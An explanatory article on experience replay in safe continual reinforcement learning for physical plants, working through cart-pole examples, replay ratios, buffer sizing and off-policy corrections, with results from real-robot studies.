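# Experience replay in safe continual reinforcement learning on physical plants

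## Learning on a physical plant and what a replay buffer holds

Experience replay is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a controller improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The controller records what it did and what happened next, and trains on that record repeatedly instead of once. The technique dates from the early 1990s and is now routine. It matters most on a real machine, where collecting each new entry takes time and sometimes damages hardware. In *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control*, de Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018) point out that exploratory actions cause wear or damage on a robot but not in a video game.

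### The cart and the pole

Control engineers call the physical system under control the *plant*. It might be a walking robot or a cooling unit. Here it is a cart on a short track with a pole hinged on top, and the pole falls over unless the cart keeps moving underneath it.

The *state* s consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle from the vertical and angular velocity. The *action* a is the force that the motor applies during one short time step. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulated cart whose position must stay between −0.9 and 0.9 and whose pole angle must stay between −0.8 and 0.8. We use the same limits here.

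After each action the plant moves to a next state s′ and the controller receives a *reward* r. A simple scheme pays 1 for every step that ends with cart and pole inside their limits, and 0 for a step that ends in failure, after which somebody has to set the pole upright again. The *policy* π is the rule that maps the state to an action. A good policy maximises the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

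r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a policy that never drops the pole earns a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and one that fails after fifty steps earns about 39.5.

The controller doesn't know these returns in advance, so it learns to estimate them. The *critic* is a function Q(s, a), usually a neural network, that estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. It trains on *transitions*. A transition (s, a, r, s′) records one state, the action taken there, the reward and the state that followed. A *replay buffer* is a store of transitions. A stored transition contains no return, estimate of value or judgment of whether the action was wise, so the networks that train on it have to produce these.

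### One update of the critic

Training compares two estimates of the same quantity. One is the critic's present value for the stored state and action. The other, the target, combines the reward that actually arrived with the critic's value for what comes next. The gap between them is the *temporal-difference error*:

δ = r + γ Q̄(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), where a′ = π(s′)

| Quantity | Where it comes from |
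|---|---|
| s, a, r, s′ | the buffer, unchanged since the plant produced them |
| Q(s, a) | the current critic |
| a′ | the current policy, applied to the stored next state |
| Q̄(s′, a′) | a slowly updated copy of the critic |

Suppose the pole leans to the right, the controller pushes the cart to the right, and the pole comes up a little, for a reward of 1. The critic's estimate of the value of that push was 60. Its slow copy gives a value of 70 for the next state and the push that the policy would now choose there. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 70 = 70.3, so the error is 10.3. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the square of that error. If the adjustment removes a tenth of the error, the estimate moves from 60 to 61.03.

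Each weight in the slow copy, or *target network*, becomes (1 − τ) times its old value plus τ times the critic's corresponding weight, where τ is small. Without this copy, the critic's training target would jump every time the critic was updated. De Bruin and colleagues describe the copy as important for stability in deep networks.

If the same transition is replayed a day later, the stored part has not changed, but the critic may by then value the next state at 85. The target is then 85.15, and the critic has something new to learn. This is why replaying old data helps. The effect of a good or bad outcome spreads backward through the chain of states one update at a time. A fall is the clearest example. When a transition ends in failure, there is no next state to value, so the target is the reward alone, which is 0 in this scheme. Only the last push before the fall has that 0 as its target.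 The values of earlier pushes drop in later updates, as the values of the states that follow them drop.

The term Q̄(s′, a′) can be unreliable because the plant may never have executed a′ in state s′. The critic then extrapolates the value from similar transitions it was trained on. *Coverage* is the extent to which the stored transitions include the states and actions that a policy will need. Where coverage is poor, the extrapolated value enters the target as though it were data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other machines, identifies such extrapolation errors as the risk of reusing a buffer for many updates.

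The policy also trains from the buffer, but it uses less of the stored data. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the policy update draws only the stored state from the buffer. The current policy proposes an action for that state, and training shifts the policy toward actions that the critic rates higher. The stored action influences the policy only through the critic.

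### On-policy and off-policy learning

After an hour of learning, a controller's replay buffer is full of actions that the controller would no longer choose. Whether it can still train on them depends on the learning method. *On-policy* learning estimates and improves the current policy using data from that same policy. *Off-policy* learning can use data from another policy or an older version of the same one.

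*Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) illustrates the reason with a critic that estimates only the values of states. If an earlier policy made a very bad choice in some state, replaying that choice a few times lowers the state's value, even though the current policy makes a very good choice there and would never repeat the bad one. A critic that estimates Q(s, a) avoids this problem because it values the bad action separately. The record of that action stays true however the policy changes, since it describes only what followed from taking that action in that state.

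Even an off-policy method can perform badly when it replays actions that the current policy would rarely choose. Lin tried excluding from replay any action whose probability under the current policy fell below a cut-off. The state-valued method did best with a strict cut-off of 0.2. Q-learning, an off-policy method whose target uses the best-valued next action, performed about equally well with cut-offs of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, but badly with no cut-off. Value estimates in a neural network share weights, so a long run of bad experiences can wrongly lower the values of neighbouring actions.

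On-policy methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common choice for training robots in simulation, avoid this by discarding each batch of data soon after use. This is sensible where data are easy to collect. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes Cursor Tab, a code-completion service that handles more than 400 million requests a day. It learns on-policy and keeps its data fresh by releasing a new model and collecting new responses every one and a half to two hours. A cart that takes fifty steps a second would have to run continuously for three months to produce 400 million transitions. For machines like the cart, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore points to off-policy methods with a replay buffer, but warns that stale data and repeated updates of the critic can introduce error. It does not claim that either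 approach is better in every case.

### Soft and hard limits

The reward scheme above does not require the cart to stay on its track. A crash only stops further reward, so a policy that crashes occasionally can still have a fairly good average return. *Safe reinforcement learning* adds constraints alongside the reward, and the kind of constraint matters a great deal.

Let h(s) measure how far a state lies beyond the limits. For the cart, h(s) is the larger of |x| − 0.9 and |θ| − 0.8, where x is the position and θ the angle, so a positive value means a violation. Let the cost c(s) equal h(s) when h(s) is positive, and 0 otherwise. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, contrast two ways of writing the requirement:

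- Soft: the expected sum of discounted costs, E[c(s₀) + γc(s₁) + γ²c(s₂) + …], must not exceed a budget l.
- Hard: h(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t.

The soft form limits only the average cost across runs. Suppose ninety-nine of a hundred runs have zero cost and one has a total cost of 50. The average is 0.5, which satisfies a budget of 1 even though the cart went through the end of its track in one run. Most methods that learn while operating use the soft form. They typically penalize the cost and adjust the penalty until the average meets the budget.

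*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) considers soft constraints suitable for exploration in simulation, for preferences, and for lapses that the plant can recover from, such as a slight overshoot in speed. It reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a collision on the road, an aircraft exceeding its attitude limits, or a power grid exceeding its voltage limits. Hard constraints require an accurate model and considerable caution in operation. The review recommends combining the two, with soft penalties shaping the policy during training and a hard filter checking actions as the plant executes them.

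A hard limit also requires looking ahead. A pole at an angle of 0.79 that is swinging outward fast is still inside the limit, but no available policy can keep it there. Li and colleagues therefore judge a state by the largest value that h will reach from then on under the best available policy, and count the state as feasible only if that value is at most 0. Writing a constraint in the hard form doesn't ensure that it is enforced, however. Their method learns its safety critic from data, including replayed data, and they state that it carries no guarantee by itself. They assess the trained policy's safety by experiment.

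### Learning that continues after deployment

Engineers usually train a policy in a simulator or on a fixed dataset, then install it and leave it unchanged. Behdin and colleagues call this train-then-fix. The alternative is *continual reinforcement learning*, which *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al., 2023) describes as the setting in which "the best agents never stop learning". This definition concerns the problem rather than the algorithm. Draughts, for example, does not meet it, because a program that already plays perfectly gains nothing from further learning, whatever algorithm it uses.

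A physical cart changes over time as its bearings wear, friction rises, or someone fits a heavier pole. Behdin and colleagues list ageing hardware among the causes of change after deployment, along with new goals, unforeseen situations and the effects of the controller's own actions. A controller that adapts to such changes may lose its earlier skill, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

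Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) combine the safe and continual problems in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. They treat each set of operating conditions as a task and look for the policy with the highest return on the present task, subject to two requirements. The return on every earlier task may fall at most a tolerance ε below the best policy's return on that task, and the expected costs on earlier and present tasks must stay within their budgets. Their motivating case is a Mars rover whose parts degrade and which may revisit terrain. The cart similarly returns to earlier conditions when somebody greases the bearings and restores the old low friction. The budgets in this definition are soft. Coursey and colleagues note that with hard constraints, never forgetting safety-critical behaviour would become essential.

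### Where replay came from, and four claims for it

Lin introduced experience replay in a study of a simulated creature that had to find food and avoid obstacles and moving enemies. He noted that a faster learner is likely to suffer less damage. Existing methods used each experience once and threw it away, which he thought wasteful because some experiences are rare and others, such as those involving damage, are harmful to acquire. He also set a condition that matters for continual learning, which is that the laws governing the environment must not change, or at least not rapidly, because old experience may otherwise become "irrelevant or even harmful". He warned against replaying an experience too often. If an action brings a heavy penalty 80% of the time, and the learner trains repeatedly on one occasion when it escaped the penalty, it will conclude that the action is harmless.

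The technique became widely known through the deep Q-network, a neural network that learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the most recent million frames and trained on random batches of 32. Their program beat all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. They credited replay with three advantages. Each transition could be used in many updates, random sampling broke up the strong correlation between consecutive frames, and mixing data from many past policies weakened the feedback loop in which a policy determines its own training data. They also noted that their buffer overwrote its oldest entries and treated all the others as equally important.

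A robot cannot be restarted as freely as an Atari emulator, but replay has also been used on robots. As and colleagues carried out more than a hundred training runs on a real robot arm, a four-legged robot and a small race car, using off-policy methods that retain old data.

Cao and colleagues put replay to work in a still more demanding setting, a learner that must keep its plant safe while it adapts, with a backup controller that takes over near the safety limit. They give the buffer four merits:

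1. It reduces the need for real interaction, because the learner can use past experience again.
2. It prevents the learner from forgetting what it already knows.
3. It breaks the correlation between adjacent transitions, which they say avoids sampling bias and stabilises learning.
4. It gives corrections a place to live. When the backup controller overrides the learner, the buffer stores a corrected action in place of the unsafe one.

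Their main comparisons, on the simulated cart and a real four-legged robot, are between learning with and without the backup controller. The results therefore apply to the system as a whole and cannot show how much replay contributes to its success. The following sections examine the four claims separately and discuss which parts of safety must come from outside the buffer.

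## How much real interaction replay saves

A learner that reuses each transition many times should need fewer of them. Simple counting gives an upper limit on this saving, and experiments on real robots show roughly how much of it remains in practice.

### Uses per transition

Suppose the cart's buffer is full and holds C transitions. Each step on the plant adds one transition and pushes out the oldest, so every transition stays for C steps. After each step the learner makes one update, for which it draws a batch of B transitions, all equally likely. One update therefore uses a given transition B/C times on average, and over its whole stay the transition enters training

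C × B/C = B times.

With batches of 32, a transition is used 32 times on average, whether the buffer holds ten thousand transitions or a million. Capacity affects only how those uses are spread over time. At 50 steps a second, a transition stays in the smaller buffer for 200 seconds and is first used after about six seconds. In the larger buffer, it stays for more than five and a half hours and is first used after about ten minutes.

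To get more out of each transition, the learner has to make more updates per step. The *replay ratio* G, which many papers call the update-to-data ratio, is the number of updates per new step on the plant. With batch size B, each transition is used G × B times on average. *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and Du, 2026) describes the deep Q-network's million-transition buffer, with a replay ratio below one, as still the usual setup. Work on real robots often uses much higher ratios.

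If an episode on the cart lasts four seconds, 10,000 transitions amount to 50 episodes, or 200 seconds of motion. The table shows how long the cart would have to run to supply the same number of training samples if the learner used each transition only once.

| Replay ratio | Average uses with batches of 32 | Running time without reuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 8 | 27 minutes |
| 1 | 32 | 1 hour 47 minutes |
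| 20 | 640 | 35 hours 33 minutes |

No learner saves this much, because the six-hundredth use of an old transition adds far less than the first use of a new one. The 200 seconds also exclude the time someone spends setting the pole upright. In *Mulligan* (2026), a study of data collection for robot arms, 200 episodes of cable routing took about 5.2 hours and produced 104 minutes of recorded motion. At that rate, recording 200 seconds of motion on the cart would take about ten minutes.

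### A robot that learned to walk in twenty minutes

In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a walking policy for a four-legged robot without a simulator or demonstrations. A separate, ready-made policy put the robot back on its feet after a fall. The robot took 20 control steps a second and acted at random for the first thousand steps. After that, the learner made 20 critic updates and one policy update between consecutive actions.

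In all four runs on foam tiles indoors, the robot learned to walk within 20,000 time steps, which is about 17 minutes of data, or 20 minutes including resets and other delays. It needed about the same amount of data on a thick foam mattress, a foot-deep layer of bark, a lawn and a sloping trail. Smith and colleagues report that an earlier system by Haarnoja and colleagues, which made one update per step, needed 160,000 steps. The newer system made 20 critic updates per step and needed an eighth as many steps, though the earlier robot was different and simpler.

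Simulations of the same robot give a cleaner comparison. Raising the replay ratio from 1 to 20 made learning faster, but the learner still needed about 30,000 steps to reach its target speed. That number fell to 25,000 or below only when the experimenters added measures to constrain the critic. The simulated robot made no progress until they limited how far each joint could move from its default angle.

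On-policy learning would take far longer. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which adds recovery interventions to PPO, converts its simulated training runs into robot time, and the resulting times are orders of magnitude longer than those 20 minutes.

High replay ratios also need fast computation. On the cart, 20 updates per step means 1,000 updates a second. Smith and colleagues' first program managed 700 a second on a workstation. Compiling the 20 updates into a single operation raised that to 2,400, while their best version in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, could keep up with only 7.5 steps a second. A program that is too slow for this can postpone its updates to the end of each episode, but in their simulations this made training slower and less stable. Postponing updates does keep the policy from changing in the middle of an episode, which is an advantage on a breakable machine. Dong,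 Hung and colleagues (2026) note in *EXPO-FT* that updating per episode or per batch of episodes can better satisfy safety requirements.

Replay shortened the time an unskilled policy controlled the robot, but it did not make any single step in that time safer. The robot fell repeatedly while it learned, with foam tiles to protect it.

### Robot arms and a footballer

A camera-guided arm has much more to learn from each step than a cart with four state variables. Recent systems for such arms all combine replay with other help. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, drew half of each training batch from 20 human demonstrations and half from the replay buffer, and made several updates per step. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced a successor, HIL-SERL, in which a human operator takes over whenever the arm is about to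 fail or gets stuck.

Newer systems start from a *vision-language-action model*, a large network already trained on recordings from many robots to turn images and instructions into movements. Dong and colleagues improved such a model with replay and human corrections. *RL Token* (2026) keeps the large model fixed and trains two small networks to refine its movements. It uses a replay ratio of 5, which it calls "essential in the low-data online regime". Its four ablations remove other components, so they do not measure how much the ratio contributes.

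Walking robots have also learned harder tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) taught a small humanoid to dribble a ball into a goal. They used eight critic updates for each policy update, and half of the training data came from demonstrations.

| Work | Task | Robot time | Success | Help besides replay |
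|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Circuit-board insertion | 20 min | 100/100 | 20 demonstrations |
| Luo and colleagues | Cable routing | 31 min | 100/100 | 20 demonstrations |
| *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* | Twelve assembly and handling tasks | 1–6 h each | 100% | Demonstrations, mostly with human corrections |
| Gao and colleagues | Scoring goals | 30 min | 100% | Demonstrations, learned memory |
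| Dong and colleagues | Eight handling tasks | 14–35 min, mean 19.1 | 30/30 on each | Pretrained model, human corrections |
| *RL Token* | Four precision tasks | 15 min–5 h | Up 40% and 60% on the two hardest full tasks | Pretrained model, optional human corrections |

The training times are not strictly comparable because, as *Mulligan* points out, some groups include resets, planned stops and computation and others do not. Luo and colleagues include all three, whereas the figures from *RL Token* exclude resets.

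Every system in the table replays old data, but so do several that failed. Dong and colleagues ran HIL-SERL on four of their own tasks, where the starting positions varied more widely than in its original tests, and it averaged 5.5 successes out of 30. With additional data it reached 27 out of 30 at picking up a cube but only 13 out of 30 at a pool shot. *Res-HIL* (2026) reports success rates of 100%, 94% and 84% for HIL-SERL on three insertion tasks, and 0% on two tasks with cables. In *BEE* (2026), where tasks last about a minute and the budget is a few tens of episodes, HIL-SERL scored 0% and the operator had to hold the controls for almost all of every episode. Replay reuses what the robot has experienced, so a robot that has hardly ever succeeded has few successes to replay, and demonstrations or a pretrained model have to supply them.

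Replay also cannot restore information missing from the stored state, as the football experiment shows. The ball often leaves the camera's view, and a policy without memory scored no goals, while a policy with memory trained on the same budget scored every time.

Luo and colleagues used a separate mechanism to reduce the physical risk. Their policy sends the arm a target position ten times a second, and a fast controller pulls the arm towards it a thousand times a second, like a spring with a damper. Without a limit, a target far inside a solid object would make the controller pull hard enough to bend pins or damage the arm. The controller therefore limits the distance between the arm and its target, which limits the force regardless of what the policy has learned.

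### Why more reuse stops helping

One difficulty with a high replay ratio comes from the way a buffer fills. The figure of G × B uses per transition is an average, and while the buffer is still growing, early transitions get far more than their share. When the buffer holds n transitions, each step uses each of them G × B/n times. A transition stored at step t has, by step T, entered training about

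G × B × ln(T/t) times.

With uniform sampling and a buffer that never fills, the learner reuses early transitions much more than late ones. In a run of 20,000 steps where training starts after the first thousand, as in the walking experiment, it uses each of the first thousand transitions three times as often as the basic figure of G × B. It uses a transition from step 10,000 0.7 times as often as that figure, and one from step 19,000 a twentieth as often. The first thousand transitions, all produced by random actions, supply about 16% of the training samples, and the last thousand supply about 0.1%. Reuse is also most intense at the start of training. With a replay ratio of 20 and batches of 32, the learner uses each random transition about 60 times in the first five seconds.

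Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) named the resulting problem in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A network that trains on a growing dataset can overfit to its earliest experience and then fail to learn from later, better evidence. Their remedy is to reset part of the agent's networks periodically and let it relearn, which consistently improved results on Atari games and simulated control tasks. This is practical because the replay buffer keeps the agent's past experience through each reset. On a real cart, however, the policy may drop the pole just after a reset, so an engineer would have to retrain it from the buffer before letting it act, or have another controller take over in the meantime.

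Critics also tend to overestimate. Suppose three possible pushes in the next state are each worth 70, but the critic, which is never exact, values them at 66, 70 and 77. Training shifts the policy towards the push with the highest estimate, so the target becomes 1 + 0.99 × 77 = 77.2 instead of 70.3. The error then spreads to the values of earlier states. Trying the overrated push on the plant will correct the mistake, but with a replay ratio of 20 the critic makes 20 updates for every new step on the plant.

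The usual remedy is to train several critics and use their lowest estimate in the target. If a second critic values the overrated push at 69, the target uses 69. REDQ trains a large ensemble of critics and takes the minimum over a random subset. In the simulations by Smith and colleagues, it reduced the steps needed at a replay ratio of 20 from about 30,000 to about 25,000. *Dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did about as well with much less computation. *Layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside a network to a common range, did better still. Smith and colleagues conclude that using one of these methods matters more than which one is used.

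Human interventions can also cause overestimation. The HIL-SERL paper advises operators against repeatedly making long interventions that end in success, because the critic then overrates the states that led up to them, especially early in training. *SCQ* (2026) suggests that unstable value estimates may also explain why the newer systems *RL Token* and EXPO-FT have shown results in only a narrow range of settings, but it does not test this on those systems.

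Finally, a network can lose its ability to learn, a problem called *plasticity loss*. One cause occurs in networks with tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. The training signal passing back through a unit is multiplied by 1 − h², where h is the unit's output, so at an output of 0.99 only 2% of the signal gets through. In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) tested two remedies for plasticity loss on a simulated four-legged robot whose goals had suddenly moved. The robot's average success during the adaptation period was 18% with neither remedy, 25% when the least useful units were re-initialised a few at a time, and 44% with layer normalisation. These learners had no replay buffer, so the experiment does not measure the harm that replay does.

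### How large the buffer should be

Zhang and Sutton (2017) found in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay* that capacity matters a great deal, even though it doesn't affect the number of uses. They noticed that researchers were using a capacity of one million for tasks ranging from video games to robot arms, and tested capacities from a hundred upwards on a maze, a simulated lunar landing and the game Pong.

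In the maze, an agent with a neural network learned nothing with a buffer of 100 transitions and learned quickly with 10,000, but failed to find the best route with 100,000 or a million. In the lunar landing task, a buffer of 1,000 worked best of the buffers, and the agent failed with very large ones. Zhang and Sutton suggest a trade-off in which a small buffer holds fresh data from nearly identical situations, while a large one holds varied data from outdated policies.

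They also blame delay. If the learner draws one transition per step from a full buffer of size m, the chance that it uses a new transition within k steps is

1 − (1 − 1/m)ᵏ.

If a learner draws one stored transition uniformly at random per step, its chance of replaying a new transition within a hundred steps is 63% with a buffer of 100 and 0.01% with a buffer of a million. If the cart meets a rare danger, a learner with a huge buffer may therefore act for a long time before that experience has any effect. Zhang and Sutton's *combined experience replay* addresses this by adding the newest transition to every batch. This made learning much less sensitive to buffer size in a maze task and helped in a lunar landing task, but made little difference in Pong.

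Panahi and colleagues summarise later research, including a 2020 study by Fedus and colleagues, as finding that large buffers nearly always perform better, with exceptions in some games. They also cite the Fedus study as finding that old data are critical when rewards are hard to find, and that results depend heavily on the number of updates per transition. A robot that learns in 20,000 steps never fills a buffer with a capacity of one million transitions, so that limit has little effect. The choice of capacity becomes important when learning continues for days.

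Storage is a separate constraint. Each cart transition has ten numbers, so a million transitions fit in about 40 megabytes. A robot that records two 224 × 224-pixel colour images per step, as in EXPO-FT, would need about 300 gigabytes for a million steps.

Panahi and colleagues looked for a way to compress the buffer and found that keeping only every tenth transition fails. Each update's target uses the value of the next state. In the full buffer, another transition starts from that state, so other updates keep its value accurate. In the thinned buffer, usually no transition starts there, so no update corrects the value directly. In a simulated ball-and-maze task, the value estimates of a learner with such a buffer diverged.

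Endpoint Replay keeps the most recent transitions whole and compresses older ones into ten-step jumps, each starting where the previous one ended. For the cart, a jump covers a fifth of a second. Each jump stores the first state and action, the discounted reward collected over the ten steps (9.56 if the pole stays up), and the state and action ten steps later. Each batch of 32 contains 28 recent transitions and four jumps.

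With a tenth of the usual storage, this method did slightly better overall than a million-transition buffer on twelve Atari games, scoring higher on six, lower on five and the same on one. With a fiftieth of the storage, it did slightly worse than the large buffer, although the paper's summary describes both versions as matching it. The smaller version may have done worse because its 10,000 recent transitions and 10,000 jumps cover only about the last 110,000 steps.

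Endpoint Replay saves memory but not interaction, and it needs care on a physical plant because it can overvalue actions with random outcomes. The rewards inside a jump come from an older and probably worse policy, so the method corrects for pessimism by giving more weight to outcomes that beat the current estimate than to those that fall short. Suppose a push drops the pole four times out of five, for a return of 0, and otherwise leads to a return of 100. The average return is 20, but if better-than-expected outcomes count nine times as much as worse ones, the learned value is about 69. Panahi and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the best policy when the same action always has the same result, and say that it would not suit highly random environments.

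### Learning with no buffer

Besides saving real interaction, replay is used because neural networks are supposed to become unstable if they train on each transition as it arrives. Two studies from 2024, by Elsayed and colleagues and by Vasan and colleagues, challenged this with *streaming* learners, which make one update from each transition and then discard it. According to Vitchutripop and colleagues, Vasan and colleagues trained a robot arm to reach for targets and a robot vacuum cleaner to navigate, both from scratch.

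These learners replace the buffer with other safeguards. An *eligibility trace* z keeps a fading record of how recent steps depended on each of the network's weights. After a fall, a streaming learner with a trace can therefore adjust the values of the last several steps at once. Elsayed and colleagues also limit the size of each change. Their optimiser caps the step size α at

1 / (κ × max(|δ|, 1) × ‖z‖₁),

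where δ is the temporal-difference error, ‖z‖₁ is the total size of the trace and κ is a constant. The larger the surprise, the smaller the step size, so a single odd transition cannot wreck the network.

Vitchutripop and colleagues tested streaming learners on a simulated four-legged robot already trained to walk with PPO. After 500,000 steps under familiar conditions, they jammed one of its legs, moved its goals or changed the friction of the floor, then let it learn for another 1.5 million steps. With the jammed leg, the original policy reached its goal in 6% of attempts. The best streaming learner peaked at 97% and averaged 75% over the whole period. A streaming learner with Adam, the standard optimiser, peaked at 19%, and PPO with ordinary batches peaked at 49%. When the floor's friction changed, the best streaming learner peaked at 68% but averaged only 28%.

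Smaller, bounded steps and normalisation can provide much of the stability that replay gives a neural network while it learns. Some of the stability that people credit to the buffer may depend on these measures in replay learners too. Zhang and Sutton had already found that a learner without a buffer was almost the best of all in their lunar landing task, although it learned nothing in the maze with the same kind of network.

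The evidence that replay saves interaction is stronger. At the cart's 50 steps a second, the 1.5 million steps used to adapt a policy that could already walk would take more than eight hours. The robot in *A Walk in the Park* learned from scratch in 20,000 steps. The tasks differ, and Vitchutripop and colleagues compared streaming with PPO but not with any replay learner, so the two figures don't show exactly how much extra interaction is needed when data is discarded. But researchers who work on streaming accept that it needs more. Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026), in *Squeezing More from the Stream*, call streaming learners "notoriously sample-inefficient". They narrow the gap on video games by also training the network to predict its own future internal representations, so that it learns more from each frame before discarding it.

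Learners without a replay buffer are also still not consistently stable. In a simulated task where an arm pushes a cube to a new position, the best streaming learner reached 78% success, then fell to about 20% as it kept learning. Results on the jammed leg were good, but even there, one of the two bounded optimisers produced policies whose success rate changed by an average of 12 percentage points between consecutive checks. An experimenter using a simulator can keep the best policy and ignore the rest, but a plant that learns during operation also has to run under the bad ones.

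## What random replay does to sampling bias

Cao and colleagues say the replay buffer avoids sampling bias by breaking the correlation between adjacent transitions. Introductory texts make similar claims. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that random draws make the training samples approximately independent and identically distributed, as the usual methods for training networks assume. *Learning to Play* (2026) also says the buffer breaks correlations over time, but adds that later analysis found possible problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says replay only approximates independent and identically distributed data, because the policy kept changing while the buffer filled.

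At least four problems are called sampling bias, and shuffling the data fixes only the correlation between samples, where one sample helps to predict the next. Shuffling does not remove bias, which is a systematic difference between the composition of the samples and what the learner needs.

| Problem | On the cart | Effect of shuffling | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation in time | Neighbouring steps show almost the same lean | Removes most of it | Random batches |
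| Policy mismatch | The buffer holds pushes that the current policy would not make | None | Weights on actions, or skipping some old transitions |
| Distorted sampling | The learner replays falls ten times as often as they occurred | None | Weights on samples |
| Missing states | The cart has never been near the left end of the track | None | New data |

### Correlation in time

Suppose the pole leaned left in 9,000 of 10,000 stored steps and right in 1,000, in long stretches. If a learner trains on the steps in order, its network adjusts to many batches of left leans, then to a run of right leans. After shuffling, a typical batch of 32 contains about 29 left leans and three right ones. This makes learning steadier, but nine-tenths of the training data are still left leans.

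Di Castro Shashua, Mannor and Di Castro (2022), in *Analysis of Stochastic Processes through Replay Buffers*, worked out how much correlation remains. Let C_Z(k) be the covariance between two values k steps apart in the original stream. If the learner samples uniformly from a buffer of N transitions, the covariance between the averages of two batches drawn τ steps apart is

C_Y(τ) = (1/N²) × Σ (N − |d|) × C_Z(τ + d), with d running from −(N − 1) to N − 1.

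Two random draws can come from anywhere in the buffer, so the formula averages over all the gaps between them. Suppose the pole's angle has a correlation of 0.98 between neighbouring steps, and the correlation shrinks by that factor with every further step. With a buffer of 10,000, single draws from successive batches have a correlation of about 0.01. With a buffer of 100, it is 0.56, because everything in the buffer comes from the same two seconds.

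Random replay mainly reduces variance. Under the same assumption, the average of 32 consecutive steps is about as reliable as the average of 1.2 independent steps, while the average of 32 random draws from the larger buffer is about as reliable as the average of 25. The formula also requires the stream's statistics to stay constant, as they would under a fixed policy on an unchanged plant. They change when a learner keeps improving its policy.

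### Old actions under a new policy

One-step Q-learning does not need to correct for which policy chose a stored action, because it estimates Q(s, a) separately for each action and the only later action in the target, a′, comes from the current policy. De Bruin and colleagues use a Q-learning critic in their learner, so they make no such correction.

The argument fails for a *multi-step return*, which adds up several stored rewards before using the critic's estimate. Learners use such returns because news of a fall then travels back several steps in one update. The two-step target is

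r₀ + γr₁ + γ²Q̄(s₂, π(s₂)).

Here r₁ depends on a₁, which the old policy chose. Suppose a good first push left the pole recoverable, but the old policy then pushed the wrong way four times out of five and dropped it. The current policy always pushes the right way, which earns 1 and leads to a state worth 70. Under the current policy, the first push is therefore worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 × 70 = 70.6. The stored data give a target of 70.6 in a fifth of cases and 1 in the rest, so the critic learns their average, 14.9.

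An *importance weight* can correct this. For an action it is the ratio

ρ = π(a | s) / μ(a | s),

where π is the current policy and μ the policy that chose the action. The successful second push has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and the wrong one a weight of 0, so the weighted average is 0.2 × 5 × 70.6 = 70.6. Over longer returns the weights multiply. If the policies differed in this way on four successive steps, only one stored run in 625 would count, with a weight of 625. The estimate would be right on average and wildly variable in practice. Such products cause more trouble still when engineers use whole recorded runs to judge a new policy.

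*Retrace*, a method by Munos and colleagues, limits the variability by capping each weight at 1. Its target G is

Gₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) + γ min(1, ρₜ₊₁) × [Gₜ₊₁ − Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)],

where V(s) is the value of a state under the current policy. If the current policy would never have taken the next stored action, the last term vanishes and the target relies on the critic's estimate, as in one-step learning. If the current policy is at least as likely to take the action as the old one was, the later rewards count in full.

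### Remember and Forget replay

Policy mismatch can still cause harm when the targets are correct, which is why Lin's Q-learner needed a probability cut-off. In *Remember and Forget for Experience Replay*, Novati and Koumoutsakos (2018) developed a more elaborate remedy with two rules.

A transition is *near-policy* if its ratio ρ lies between 1/c and c, and *far-policy* otherwise. The limit c starts at 5 and falls towards 1 during training. The first rule excludes far-policy transitions from the ordinary updates of the critic and policy. The second rule adds a penalty that pulls the current policy towards the policies that filled the buffer. When more than a tenth of the buffer is far-policy, the learner gives the penalty more weight and the reward less.

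The limit is much stricter for a machine with many motors. Suppose a policy adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each motor command, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a stored action equals the old policy's average action. On the cart, shifting the average force by 0.1 gives ρ = 0.88, and the transition stays near-policy until the shift reaches about 0.36. On a humanoid with 17 motors, the same shift of 0.1 in every motor gives ρ = 0.12, below the initial limit of 0.2. The first rule alone would discard most of the data soon after the policy changed.

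Novati and Koumoutsakos tested the two rules on simulated robots, with five training runs per task. With DDPG, a widely used off-policy method that has a critic and a deterministic policy, the first rule alone did not produce good results. Both rules together stabilised learning and greatly improved returns, especially on complicated bodies such as the humanoid. With ordinary replay, the policy often swung between the extremes of its motor range, which would be hard on a real robot's gears. Ordinary replay did learn faster on swimming and standing up, two tasks where such extreme commands work well.

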